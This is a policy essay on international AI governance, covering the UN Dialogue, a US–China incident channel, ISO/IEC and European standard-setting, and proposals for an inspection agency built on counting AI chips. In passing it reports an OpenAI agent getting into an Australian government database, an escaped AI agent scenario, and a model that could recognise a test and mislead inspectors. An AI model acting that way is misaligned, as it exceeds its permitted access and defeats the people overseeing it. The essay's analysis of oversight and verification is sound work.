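The argument for the UN is mostly about legitimacy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* explains that many countries behind the Dialogue see the UN as the only platform where all of them can shape the rules. Before the Dialogue existed, 118 countries belonged to no significant international initiative on AI governance, according to a World Economic Forum figure in AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*.

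The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) acknowledges that the same openness makes agreement harder. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) identifies three other problems: a lack of money, rivalry between the United States and China, and no means of enforcement.

One argument for a small group is that very few governments have leading AI developers on their territory. The United States and China together account for 90% of the computing power in the largest known clusters, so rules accepted by those two would cover most of the danger for now. A few officials can also discuss test results that no company would show to 193 delegations.

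Most of the small groups include either the United States or China, but not both. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the international network of AI institutes. In July 2026, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The American-led Pax Silica has 24 signatories and aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals.

The exception came in September 2026, when China and the United States agreed after Xi's visit to Washington to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and planned a dialogue on risks and benefits for November (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, noted that the Chinese statement was a single page with few details. The channel could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack by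 the other, though it does not limit what anyone builds. Such a mistake is a real danger that only these two governments can reduce between themselves.

The current American position leaves room for little else. Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". He repeated the warning a year later, when France convened the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Yet the United States also let the Dialogue's founding resolution pass without a vote, signed in New Delhi and made the deal with Xi. It seems to object to institutions with authority over it more than to talking.

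A deal between the United States and China also leaves out the people elsewhere whom their AI systems may harm. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, according to Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australia is not part of the American–Chinese channel. A two-state agreement would not last if cheaper hardware and downloadable models let many more countries build dangerous systems.

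History suggests that agreement among a small group of states has to come first. PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) compares the present with 1953, when Washington and Moscow seemed just as unlikely to open up their nuclear work. The IAEA began operating four years later because both had concluded that seeing some of each other's activities was better than seeing none. The precedent supports starting with a small group more than it supports inspecting the leading AI laboratories, because the IAEA's compulsory safeguards never covered the two superpowers' weapons.

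Limits on what developers may build therefore depend mainly on the United States and China, while incident reporting needs the participation of every country that could be a victim. At the Security Council meeting, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for international arrangements to report incidents, and Bengio asked for a common definition of an incident, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Agreeing on that definition would be a sensible goal for the Dialogue in May 2027. The American–Chinese channel also needs a definition, and governments could agree on one without accepting a new authority.

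## How technical standards are made and gain legal force

Standards committees could write a common definition of an AI incident. For more than a century, engineers have used such committees to agree on definitions and test methods, mostly for products like screws and plugs. Some committees now work on AI and synthetic DNA.

A technical standard is a document that sets agreed requirements or methods for products, processes or management. Nobody has to follow it unless a law or contract refers to it. A regulation is compulsory because a legislature or public authority has issued it. A principle states an aim but not how to reach it. For software that looks for tumours in scans, the principle might be that AI should be accurate. A standard could specify how to measure the software's error rate, so that two laboratories get comparable results, and a regulation could forbid hospitals to use software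 whose error rate exceeds a certain limit.

### One AI standard from proposal to publication

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are non-governmental organisations in Geneva. Their members are national standards bodies, one for each country. Some are private associations, like the American National Standards Institute, and others are government agencies, like China's. Since 2017 ISO and IEC have run a joint committee on AI, SC 42, and the American institute provides its secretariat.

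Each national body chooses whether to join a committee as a participating or observing member. Participating members must vote on every formal question and contribute to meetings. Observing members receive the documents and may comment and attend meetings. According to ISO, SC 42 had 31 participating and 16 observing members in December 2020.

The committee's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. The directives of ISO/IEC (2026) set out the route for such a project:

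1. A national body or another authorised organisation makes a proposal. Two thirds of the participating members that vote must approve it, and in a committee of SC 42's size at least five must promise experts.
2. The experts write a working draft. They act in a personal capacity and continue until they reach consensus.
3. The committee draft goes to participating and observing members, who have at least eight weeks to comment. The committee must respond to every comment.
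4. The enquiry draft goes to every national body for a 12-week vote, and many national bodies ask the public for comments. For ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Standards Hub told British readers that they had until 2 January 2023.
5. ISO and IEC publish the standard. If the committee has made technical changes since the enquiry, national bodies first vote on a final draft. The one for 42001, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), came out on 22 September 2023, and the finished standard followed on 18 December.

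ISO and IEC now cancel any project that has not reached its final vote within 36 months, unless the committee obtains an extension of up to a year. Few treaty negotiations have a deadline that would end them if missed.

An organisation that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess how its systems could affect people, and keep checking and improving its procedures. Outside auditors can certify that it does so, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. But the standard sets no limit on a model's capabilities. A developer could therefore release a dangerous model and keep its certificate, so long as it had followed and documented its own process.

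### How the votes are counted

Consensus has a looser meaning here than in disarmament talks. ISO and IEC define it as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders judge whether it has been reached, and the directives expressly deny objectors a veto. A single country therefore cannot stop a draft the way Russia stopped the agenda of the weapons conference in November 2026.

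An enquiry draft has to pass two tests:

- At least two thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour.
- No more than a quarter of all votes cast are against, including those of observing members and of national bodies outside the committee.

Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments.

Suppose 22 participating members vote for a draft and eight vote against. That is 73% in favour, so the draft passes the first test. Eight observing members also vote, three of them against. There are now 11 negative votes out of 38, or 29%, so the draft fails. If only one observing member had voted against, there would have been nine negative votes out of 38, or 24%, and the draft would have passed.

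The rule on technical comments can also change the result. If two of the three observing members had objected without giving technical reasons, their votes would not be counted. That would leave nine negatives out of 36, exactly a quarter, and the draft would pass. A country with a political objection therefore needs an engineer who can find a technical fault in the draft, so that its vote is counted.

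If only the participating members had voted, their eight negative votes would have been 27% of the total, enough to defeat the draft under the second test. When nobody else votes, a draft in effect needs three quarters in favour, so the two-thirds test is redundant. Votes from outside the committee can save or defeat a draft. After a defeat, the committee can revise the text and try again, publish it as a less authoritative technical specification, or abandon it.

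### How trade law favours international standards

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires all members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to base their product regulations on relevant international standards. They may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety. If a regulation follows the standard, WTO judges will presume that it does not restrict trade unnecessarily.

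Peru used this rule against the EU in a case that ended in 2002. EU law reserved the name "sardines" for one European species, while an international food standard let sellers use it for other species with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines". The judges ruled for Peru and held that a standard can count as international even if the standards body did not adopt it by consensus. The EU then changed its law.

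By the same reasoning, a country whose AI rules are much stricter than ISO's might have to defend them. It would have a fair chance of winning, since the complaining state must show that ISO's standard would achieve the stricter country's aim. The agreement covers only goods, though, and many AI systems reach their users as online services. Enforcement is also weaker than in 2002, because the WTO's appeal body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. For now, trade law probably influences AI rules mainly by giving officials a reason to start from ISO's text.

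### European law and the missing AI standards

EU law gives some standards a more direct legal effect. The European Commission asks a recognised European organisation to write a standard in support of a particular law. It then assesses the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From that point, authorities presume that a company following the standard complies with the legal requirements it covers. A company can use another method, but it must then show that the method satisfies the law, so most companies are likely to prefer the standard.

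The EU's AI Act relies on this system for "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on risk management, data, human oversight and other subjects. Their joint committee, JTC 21, missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that one standard, on quality management, had come out that month and the rest were still in development. A published standard creates the legal presumption only once the Commission cites it.

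In mid-2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI, partly because the standards were missing. The rules will apply to uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to AI inside regulated products such as toys from 2 August 2028, 12 months later than planned. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only gained time. This is a fair description of the postponement, though applying the rules without standards would have left companies guessing what "acceptable" risk meant.

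According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the Commission has since proposed cutting the average time for a European standard from six years to four, partly through clearer deadlines and wider use of specifications from other organisations. Even four years is slow for AI, given that OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four years before the proposal.

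The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's rules on quality management, which might have been quicker, but rejected it because the standard and the law have different objectives and different ideas of risk. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act is concerned with the probability and severity of harm. CEN and CENELEC have still adopted 42001 as a European standard, and ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2026) is the Slovenian edition. Companies can use the standard, but doing so does not give them the legal presumption that they comply with the Act.

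The delayed standards also do not cover the most capable general-purpose models, for which the Commission had not requested any standards by October 2026. It refers developers of these models to a voluntary code of practice, which does not give them the presumption either.

### The telecommunication union and the engineers' association

Two other organisations write AI standards for worldwide use. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for communications technology. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association that began in the United States and is responsible for the Wi-Fi standards.

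| | ISO and IEC | ITU | IEEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | National standards bodies | Governments, with companies and universities in a lesser role | Individuals and companies |
| Who approves a standard | National bodies, one vote each | Governments, if the text affects policy or regulation | A group of voters formed for each project |
| Threshold | Two thirds of participating members in favour; no more than a quarter of all votes against | No objection from any government at the final meeting | Three quarters of ballots returned, and three quarters of yes and no votes in favour |

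ITU has a faster procedure for purely technical texts, in which companies can comment and approval may take only weeks. But a standard on facial recognition, for example, could have policy implications, and one government could then block it. ITU's main advantage is that nearly every government belongs, including many whose national standards bodies rarely send anyone to SC 42. Most of its standards are also free to download.

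Individual experts can join IEEE more easily, and its rules limit any one interest group, such as manufacturers, to a third of the voters on a project. Its 2021 standard IEEE 7000 sets out a process for identifying ethical concerns while engineers design a system. But IEEE has no government backing, so its standards depend even more on companies and regulators choosing to use them.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

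Standards also matter for biosecurity. Laboratories order genes from specialised companies, which make them from a digital sequence. Without checks, someone could order parts of a dangerous virus. A group of producers began screening orders voluntarily in 2009. In 2024 ISO published ISO 20688-2, a standard for producing synthetic genes and controlling their quality. It includes screening the ordered sequences and checking the customer.

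This fills a small part of the gap left by the Biological Weapons Convention, which places no direct duties on companies. ISO cannot compel anyone to screen either, and a buyer with bad intentions will look for a supplier that does not. Governments could take some business away from those suppliers by requiring researchers who receive grants to buy only from companies that screen. In 2024 the United States adopted a framework that would have required this of federally funded researchers, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

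The technology has also changed since ISO wrote the standard. In October 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. Software makers then updated their products, and the new versions caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. ISO normally reviews a standard only every five years, so a general duty to screen will last longer than a description of one method. But because the duty is general, a company with poor software may still be able to meet the standard.

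### Who sits in the committees

An NGO can enter ISO's work in two ways. It can join its country's national body, often for a fee, and help decide the national vote. Or it can apply for liaison status, which is separate from UN accreditation:

- **Category A** is for non-profit organisations with members worldwide or across a broad region. They can attend committee meetings, nominate experts and propose new standards.
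- **Category B** lets intergovernmental organisations follow a committee's work.
- **Category C** does not require a membership. It gives an organisation a place in one working group, which it cannot lead, and it can attend the full committee only by invitation.

Liaison organisations cannot vote, whatever their category, but committees must treat their comments like those of national bodies. To obtain liaison status, an organisation applies to ISO or IEC headquarters, which checks its eligibility and consults the national body of its home country. Two thirds of the participating members that vote must then approve the application.

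ISO lists 29 organisations in liaison with SC 42, including Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the Partnership on AI in category A, and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law in category C. None of the 29 specialises in catastrophic risk. A small research institute without members would have to use category C, where it could improve a draft but not propose a new one on, say, loss of control.

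Time is probably a greater obstacle than the formal rules. A standard takes years of meetings, which a technology company can treat as part of an employee's job. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) found that civil society groups, small companies and many delegations from developing countries lack the money and time. It also reports that staff of the largest companies attend for up to 80 hours a week, which makes sense only as a combined total for several people. The EU pays some of the costs of weaker groups, including an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 to the trade union confederation, but this must cover their work on all standards, not only AI.

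*Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group critical of business lobbying, contains the best-known count of who takes part in JTC 21. Researchers searched the internet, mainly LinkedIn, and found 143 people who said they worked on the committee. Of these, 55% worked for companies (54 people) or consultancies (24), and only 9% (13) came from civil society. Large companies can also join several national delegations through their branches. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who expressed much the same opinion and turned out to have the same line manager.

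The Commission conceded to the campaigners that industry had a majority, but in February 2026 it cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Neither figure is reliable. The campaigners found fewer than half of JTC 21's more than 300 experts, and those who advertise their role online may be more likely than others to sell consultancy. The questionnaire's "independents" could include some of the same consultants.

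CEN and CENELEC could settle the matter by publishing each expert's employer, but their code of conduct restricts what participants can reveal about one another's affiliations. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Commission replied that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law and that releasing them would harm the two organisations' commercial interests, since they sell standards. That argument is reasonable for drafts but much weaker for a list of employers, which nobody sells. On 27 November, the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, announced that she wanted the Commission to secure more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

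### Do companies weaken the safety content?

Strict requirements cost companies money, so they have an obvious motive to seek weaker standards. They also have the opportunity, because a working group often starts with no draft and calls for contributions, and a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the first draft. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in the European work for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the closer a standard is to a company's policy, the easier it is for the company to comply. The chair of JTC 21, Sebastian Hallensleben, said many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. He also acknowledged that standards tend to prescribe a process instead of an outcome, which makes the outcome harder to enforce.

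This makes a weakening effect plausible but does not demonstrate one. The campaigners did not compare successive drafts to see which safety requirements disappeared, or at whose request. Committees may also prefer process standards because nobody yet knows how to measure many of the relevant outcomes. IEEE 7000 prescribes a process too, although IEEE's rules cap each interest group at a third of the votes. A committee with fewer company employees might therefore write a better process standard for advanced AI but still be unable to set a safe limit on a model's capabilities.

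Companies sometimes want stronger rules. DNA producers that already paid for screening had good reason to want their competitors to screen too, and they knew how to screen. A large AI developer with an expensive safety team might reason similarly, though it could also favour paperwork that small rivals cannot afford. Paying for more independent experts and disclosing who employs the other participants would be better than excluding companies from standard-setting, since companies have much of the technical knowledge.

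A regulator's power to refuse a standard may matter more than who sits on the committee that writes it. The Commission was able to reject ISO/IEC 42001 because it could compare the standard with requirements already in the AI Act. It also reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail in their technical requirements. A government that adopts an ISO standard on AI without a law of its own has no such requirements to compare it with, so in practice it accepts whatever level of safety the committee agreed on.

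## Risks no treaty foresaw, and proposals for new bodies

ISO and IEC started work on AI by setting up another committee, which needed no treaty. International bodies usually deal with a new risk similarly, by stretching their mandate, the written task and powers that states have given them. The alternative is to found a new body, which requires states to agree first on who belongs to it, who pays and how it makes decisions.

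### How a body stretches its mandate

The easiest way for an existing body to address a new risk is for its governing meeting to decide that the risk falls within the body's mandate. The meeting can then order a study, set up an expert group or adopt recommendations without parliamentary approval. Amending a treaty is harder because an amendment usually takes effect only after enough states ratify it.

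Judges occasionally enforce the limits of a mandate. In 1993 WHO's assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons would breach international law. In July 1996 the court declined to answer, by 11 votes to three. It held that WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but that the legality of using them lay outside its functions. On the same day, the court did answer a similar question from the UN General Assembly, because the General Assembly's mandate covers almost everything.

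When a body stretches its mandate to cover a new subject, it brings its existing members, budget and decision rule, whether or not they suit that subject. This is a more common problem than litigation, as few stretched mandates end up in court.

### Two groups for asteroids

The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space dates from 1959, two years after the first satellite. It now has more than 100 member states and decides by consensus. In 2013 it endorsed two new groups to deal with asteroids, and the General Assembly backed them.

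The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA coordinates, links observatories with the centres that calculate orbits. It had 61 signatories from 28 countries in February 2025 (IAWN 2025) and 81 members by that October. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together the space agencies that would have to fly a mission. The European Space Agency chairs it, and the UN's space office serves as its secretariat. Its purpose is to "prepare for an international response" to a threatening object (SMPAG, *Space Mission Planning Advisory Group*).

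Neither group can order a government to do anything. Their main asset is a set of thresholds that they agreed years before any asteroid reached them:

| Step | Chance of impact | Size | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN warns all UN members | Over 1% | Over 10 m | No limit |
| Countries begin preparing on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 m | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning missions | Over 1% | Over 50 m | Within 50 years |

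SMPAG's paper on these criteria explains that nobody would launch a spacecraft to stop an object of 10 to 20 metres, but a warning could still help people on the ground. The meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 was about 20 metres across. It damaged more than 7,200 buildings and injured more than 1,500 people, who had not been warned to stay away from windows. Flying glass caused many of the injuries.

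### Asteroid 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile found an asteroid that had passed Earth two days earlier. The first calculations gave it about a 0.05% chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032, but by 27 January the chance had risen to 1%. One centre in California and two in Italy had calculated the orbit separately. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) began preparing a notice only once all three agreed that the asteroid had crossed the 1% threshold, according to SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025).

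IAWN issued its first notice, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), on 29 January. It gave the asteroid a 1.3% chance of hitting Earth and estimated its size at 40 to 90 metres, large enough to cause blast damage up to 50 km away. The possible impact sites lay along a line from the eastern Pacific through northern South America and Africa to South Asia. The UN's space office sent the notice to every member state, including many along that line with little capacity to track asteroids themselves.

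The chance kept rising for three more weeks, for a reason that is simple geometry. Astronomers could not say exactly where the asteroid would be on the day, only that it would be somewhere along a narrow stretch of space that also contained Earth. If every point on the stretch is equally likely,

chance of impact ≈ width of Earth ÷ length of the stretch

Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so a 1.3% chance corresponds to a stretch of roughly 980,000 km and a 3.1% chance to one of about 410,000 km. As new observations shortened the stretch, the chance grew while Earth was inside it, then fell sharply once Earth was outside. The real calculations are more complex because some points are more likely than others, but they follow the same pattern.

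The asteroid's chance of hitting Earth peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025, above the 2.7% that the much larger asteroid Apophis reached in 2004. Two or three days later it had fallen below 1%, and on 24 February IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put it at 0.004% and ended the alert to governments.

SMPAG had met on 31 January and 5 February and judged it too early to recommend a mission. The possible impact was almost eight years away, so waiting a few weeks did little harm. The decision would have been much harder if the chance of impact had still been 3% in April, when the asteroid became too faint to see. Space agencies would then have had to start building a spacecraft they would probably not need, or wait until the asteroid was next visible in June 2028, four and a half years before the possible impact.

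In *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA, Borzych (2025) counted at least 63 observatories and other instruments that contributed more than 500 observations. Having several centres that calculate orbits also proved useful, because wildfires in January forced NASA's centre to shut down a server. Borzych was reviewing the work of the office that had taken him on, but the dates and probabilities are public and show that the procedure ran as its designers intended.

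The network also had to decide how far its task extends, because the asteroid might still hit the Moon after the danger to Earth had passed. According to IAWN's *Summary* (2026), the steering committee concluded in February 2026 that it need not issue formal alerts for impacts beyond Earth, though it might do so if people were at risk there. IAWN's *2024 YR4* reports that observations from the James Webb Space Telescope ruled out the lunar impact in early March.

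So far the arrangement has only had to warn governments, which is easier than organising a deflection. A deflection that only partly succeeded could move the point of impact from one country to another. SMPAG's lawyers are studying who would be liable and whether anyone has a duty to act, but the money for their coordinator ran out in August 2024, and the group was still looking for more six months later. SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) shows that its study of nuclear devices had got as far as collecting the literature. A 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in space, so using such a device would raise a legal problem as well as a political one. The group took its decisions at that meeting unanimously, but unanimity might be harder to reach on using a nuclear device than on admitting a new member.

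Warnings will also become more common, because two new observatories should find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as astronomers do now. Roughly 99 of every 100 warnings issued at a 1% chance of impact will end in a miss, and governments that have received several may stop reading them.

### Solar geoengineering and three stretched mandates

The best-known form of solar geoengineering would spray reflective particles into the stratosphere. Three bodies have tried to fit this or related techniques into their existing work.

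In 2008 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) urged restraint in fertilising the ocean, and in 2010 they extended this to all climate-related geoengineering that might affect biodiversity. They invited governments to ensure that none went ahead without an adequate scientific basis and proper consideration of the risks. Small studies in controlled settings were exempt. The invitation creates no legal duty and nobody checks who has followed it, though campaigners call it a moratorium. The United States never joined the convention.

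The decision has still had some effect. In 2022 the founder of an American start-up released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico. In January 2023 the Mexican government announced that it would prohibit such experiments, citing the moratorium. The company continued the releases in the United States.

The London Protocol of 1996, which controls dumping at sea, offered a route to binding rules. In 2012 a private project dumped about 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the sea off western Canada to make plankton grow, which gave the protocol's parties a reason to act. Under the amendment they adopted in 2013, governments could permit listed kinds of marine geoengineering only for genuine research. Two thirds of the parties must accept the amendment before it takes effect, but only a handful had done so ten years later, and it is still not in force. Ocean fertilisation is the only technique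 on its list. The parties could add others, such as spraying seawater to brighten clouds, but the protocol would not cover aircraft in the stratosphere because it applies only to activities at sea.

The UN Environment Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, has the widest mandate of the three and has produced the least. In 2019 Switzerland and several other countries proposed an assessment of geoengineering, but withdrew the proposal after the United States and Saudi Arabia resisted it. In 2024 Switzerland proposed only an expert group on solar geoengineering. It withdrew that proposal too, after African states and some others sought a text favouring non-use of the technology and other governments refused. At the December 2025 session, nobody submitted a draft on geoengineering. Hassan and Thompson (2025), in *UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM*, describe a lot of informal discussion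 at the session, though they work for an organisation devoted to the subject and so were more likely to hear it.

The space committee also works by consensus, so the decision rule cannot explain the difference. Its members could endorse a warning network without restricting what any of them did, but solar geoengineering is something a government might choose to do, so any rule on it restricts somebody. Even a study was contentious, because some states feared it would make the technology respectable and others feared it would lead to limits on research.

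Some lawyers think the existing rules are clear enough. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) reports researchers' finding that international law weighs against solar geoengineering. Precaution is a good argument against large-scale spraying, since nobody could test its full effects without doing it, and a sudden stop would let the suppressed warming return within years. But warming is also a serious threat, and the 1992 climate convention calls for precautionary measures against it, so a government could cite precaution in favour of researching solar geoengineering as a last resort. The principle gives little help in choosing between these two readings, and no court or treaty body has the job of deciding.

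### Synthetic biology under the biodiversity convention

The CBD has gone further with synthetic biology, the design or redesign of living things by engineering their genes. In 2022 its parties set up regular "horizon-scanning", a systematic search for developments that might need attention. Their next decision, CBD's *Synthetic biology* (2024), restated the need for precaution but did not explicitly continue the regular scanning. Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2024) called the result hollow in *COP16*, written for Third World Network, which wants stricter control.

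A smaller assessment went ahead, but its experts found it unclear which applications counted as synthetic biology, according to the report of their meeting (CBD, 2026). A committee of government delegates then spent a week in Nairobi on a draft decision. When they finished on 1 August 2026, CBD's *Synthetic biology* (2026) still left open whether the parties would "adopt" the first item or merely "take note" of it. Third World Network reported that delegates had put off resolving the major differences until the full conference in Yerevan.

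The version under discussion in July would have created a new expert group and continued work in five areas, including artificial cells and the use of AI in biology. The International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity (IIFB, 2026) wanted to add the effects on Indigenous peoples and local communities. The conference ended on 31 October, and CBD's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists synthetic biology among the subjects on which the parties adopted decisions.

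The convention's purpose will shape how it uses any expert group's findings. Its delegates mostly discuss how wild species might be affected by engineered organisms, such as mosquitoes altered so that their genes spread through a whole population. A laboratory that makes a human virus more contagious is a matter for the Biological Weapons Convention if the purpose is hostile, and for WHO once people fall ill. If the purpose is peaceful and nobody has fallen ill, it is mostly left to national law.

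### Seven models for an AI institution

Several existing bodies, including ISO and the OECD, have extended their mandates to AI, but none of them can restrict what developers build. New institutions are usually proposed to fill this gap. The Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, reviewed 49 such proposals in *International AI Institutions* and sorted them into seven models by what the institution would do. The last column of the table shows how far governments had got by late 2026.

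| Model | Comparable body | What exists for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | IPCC | UN panel; *International AI Safety Report* |
| Building political consensus and setting norms | OECD, G7 | UN Dialogue, summits, voluntary codes |
| Coordinating policy and regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization | Shared testing methods and standards; no common regulation |
| Enforcing standards or restrictions | IAEA | Nothing |
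| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | A planned American–Chinese channel for incidents |
| Joint international research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Nothing on that scale |
| Distributing benefits or access | Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries | Scattered aid and training programmes |

Governments have concentrated on the first two models, which cost little and restrict nobody. Proposals for the fourth are especially common in the review. Many use the phrase "IAEA for AI", but they differ a good deal. Sam Altman of OpenAI and two colleagues suggested an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman wanted an agency that would also trace "rogue" AI to those responsible and give early warning of emergencies. Robert Trager and others would leave inspection to national regulators.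 The organisation they proposed would certify each country's system of oversight, and members would restrict trade with countries that failed certification.

Most of these plans rest on the same reasoning:

1. The most dangerous AI systems require a scarce physical input, specialised chips in large numbers, and an agency could count them.
2. Inspectors could reach the chips and find out whether their owners were keeping to agreed limits.
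3. Each major power would be safer under limits that also bound its rivals.
4. Those powers should therefore create an agency to count, inspect and report, as they did for nuclear material.

### Can an agency count the dangerous input?

California's law on advanced AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and in practice achieves perhaps 40% of that. Over 100 days it would complete about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, so reaching 10²⁶ in that time would take about 29,000 chips. With their servers and cooling, they would draw about 40 megawatts. That is hundreds of times what a small secret centrifuge plant might use, so the AI project would be far easier to find. A single Taiwanese company also makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so an agency could start by counting the chips that company produces.

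The main objection is that the amount of computation needed keeps falling, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb does not shrink in a comparable way. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation required to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If this continued for four years, six halvings would reduce the run that needed 29,000 chips to one that needed about 450. Those chips would use around 600 kilowatts, which would hardly stand out on a city's electricity grid.

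A limit could start much lower to allow for this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would require states to declare and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training. This answers the objection but greatly expands the agency's task, because it would have to monitor university laboratories and what their researchers publish, as well as a few hundred very large data centres.

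Many chips have already escaped detection. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, despite American export controls. Their central estimate of 140,000 chips would be enough for nearly five runs of the size above. An agency with the cooperation of the chip makers and both governments should do better than export officers working against one of those governments, but it would still start with an incomplete inventory.

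### Can inspectors find out what the chips are doing?

The same chips can train a dangerous AI model or recommend films, whereas plutonium is dangerous whoever holds it. Inspectors would therefore have to know what the chips were computing, which companies guard closely. Governments would also worry about spies among the inspectors.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues identified six largely independent ways to check compliance without exposing secrets. Some rely on security features in the chips, some on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and the rest on people, such as whistleblowers. As with nuclear safeguards, anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat several at once. But they acknowledge that much of the technology has not yet been built or tested against a determined opponent.

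Trager's certification scheme would avoid some of the secrecy problem because foreign inspectors would not need to enter the data centres. But it would rely on the national regulator, which might be lenient with a company that its government regarded as a strategic asset.

Counting chips would have given no warning of the break-in at Hugging Face. Preventing that sort of accident means checking how developers contain and test their systems, and even an inspector with full access could be misled if a model recognised the test. Anyone who obtains a finished model can also copy it, which is impossible with plutonium. An agency would therefore have to find a forbidden project before or during training, and finding it later would help much less than it does in nuclear inspections.

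### Would the major powers gain?

The IAEA is a poor precedent for this step, because its compulsory inspections never covered the superpowers' weapons. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is a closer match. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and sent inspectors to each other's bases. But both countries had far more warheads than they could use, and the missiles had no commercial value, whereas advanced AI is the most valuable product of some of the largest American companies.

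A government that expects to win a race has little reason to accept a limit. But Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that no state can count on winning safely, because rivals who feared its success would sabotage its data centres first. If they are right, a mutual limit looks better than the race. Their argument also weakens the case for the agency, since states that can deter each other by threatening sabotage may see no need for inspectors. Relying on such threats seems dangerous, because a government could mistake an ordinary breakdown for an attack.

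A better reason for limits is that a system its developers cannot control would threaten both countries, whoever built it. Neither side has to trust the other to accept this reason, but leaders on both sides must believe in the danger and think that a limit would reduce it. The planned incident channel between the two countries suggests that they take accidents seriously. Letting inspectors in would be a much bigger step, and the American government still rejects global governance of AI.

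How reliable inspections must be also depends on how far ahead a cheat could get. One hidden bomb would not upset the balance between states with thousands of warheads, so nuclear inspectors don't have to catch everything. If a few months of secret AI training could give one side a decisive lead, hardly any verification system would be reliable enough. If rivals could usually catch up within months, as they often have so far, cheating would gain less and imperfect inspections would be more acceptable. Nobody can yet say which case applies to the AI systems that worry people most.

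For now, the first step of the argument is mostly sound, and the second could become sound with several years of engineering, but the third has little support in either capital. The engineering is still worth funding, because a government that changed its mind after an accident would want an agreement quickly and could not wait for someone to design the monitoring devices.

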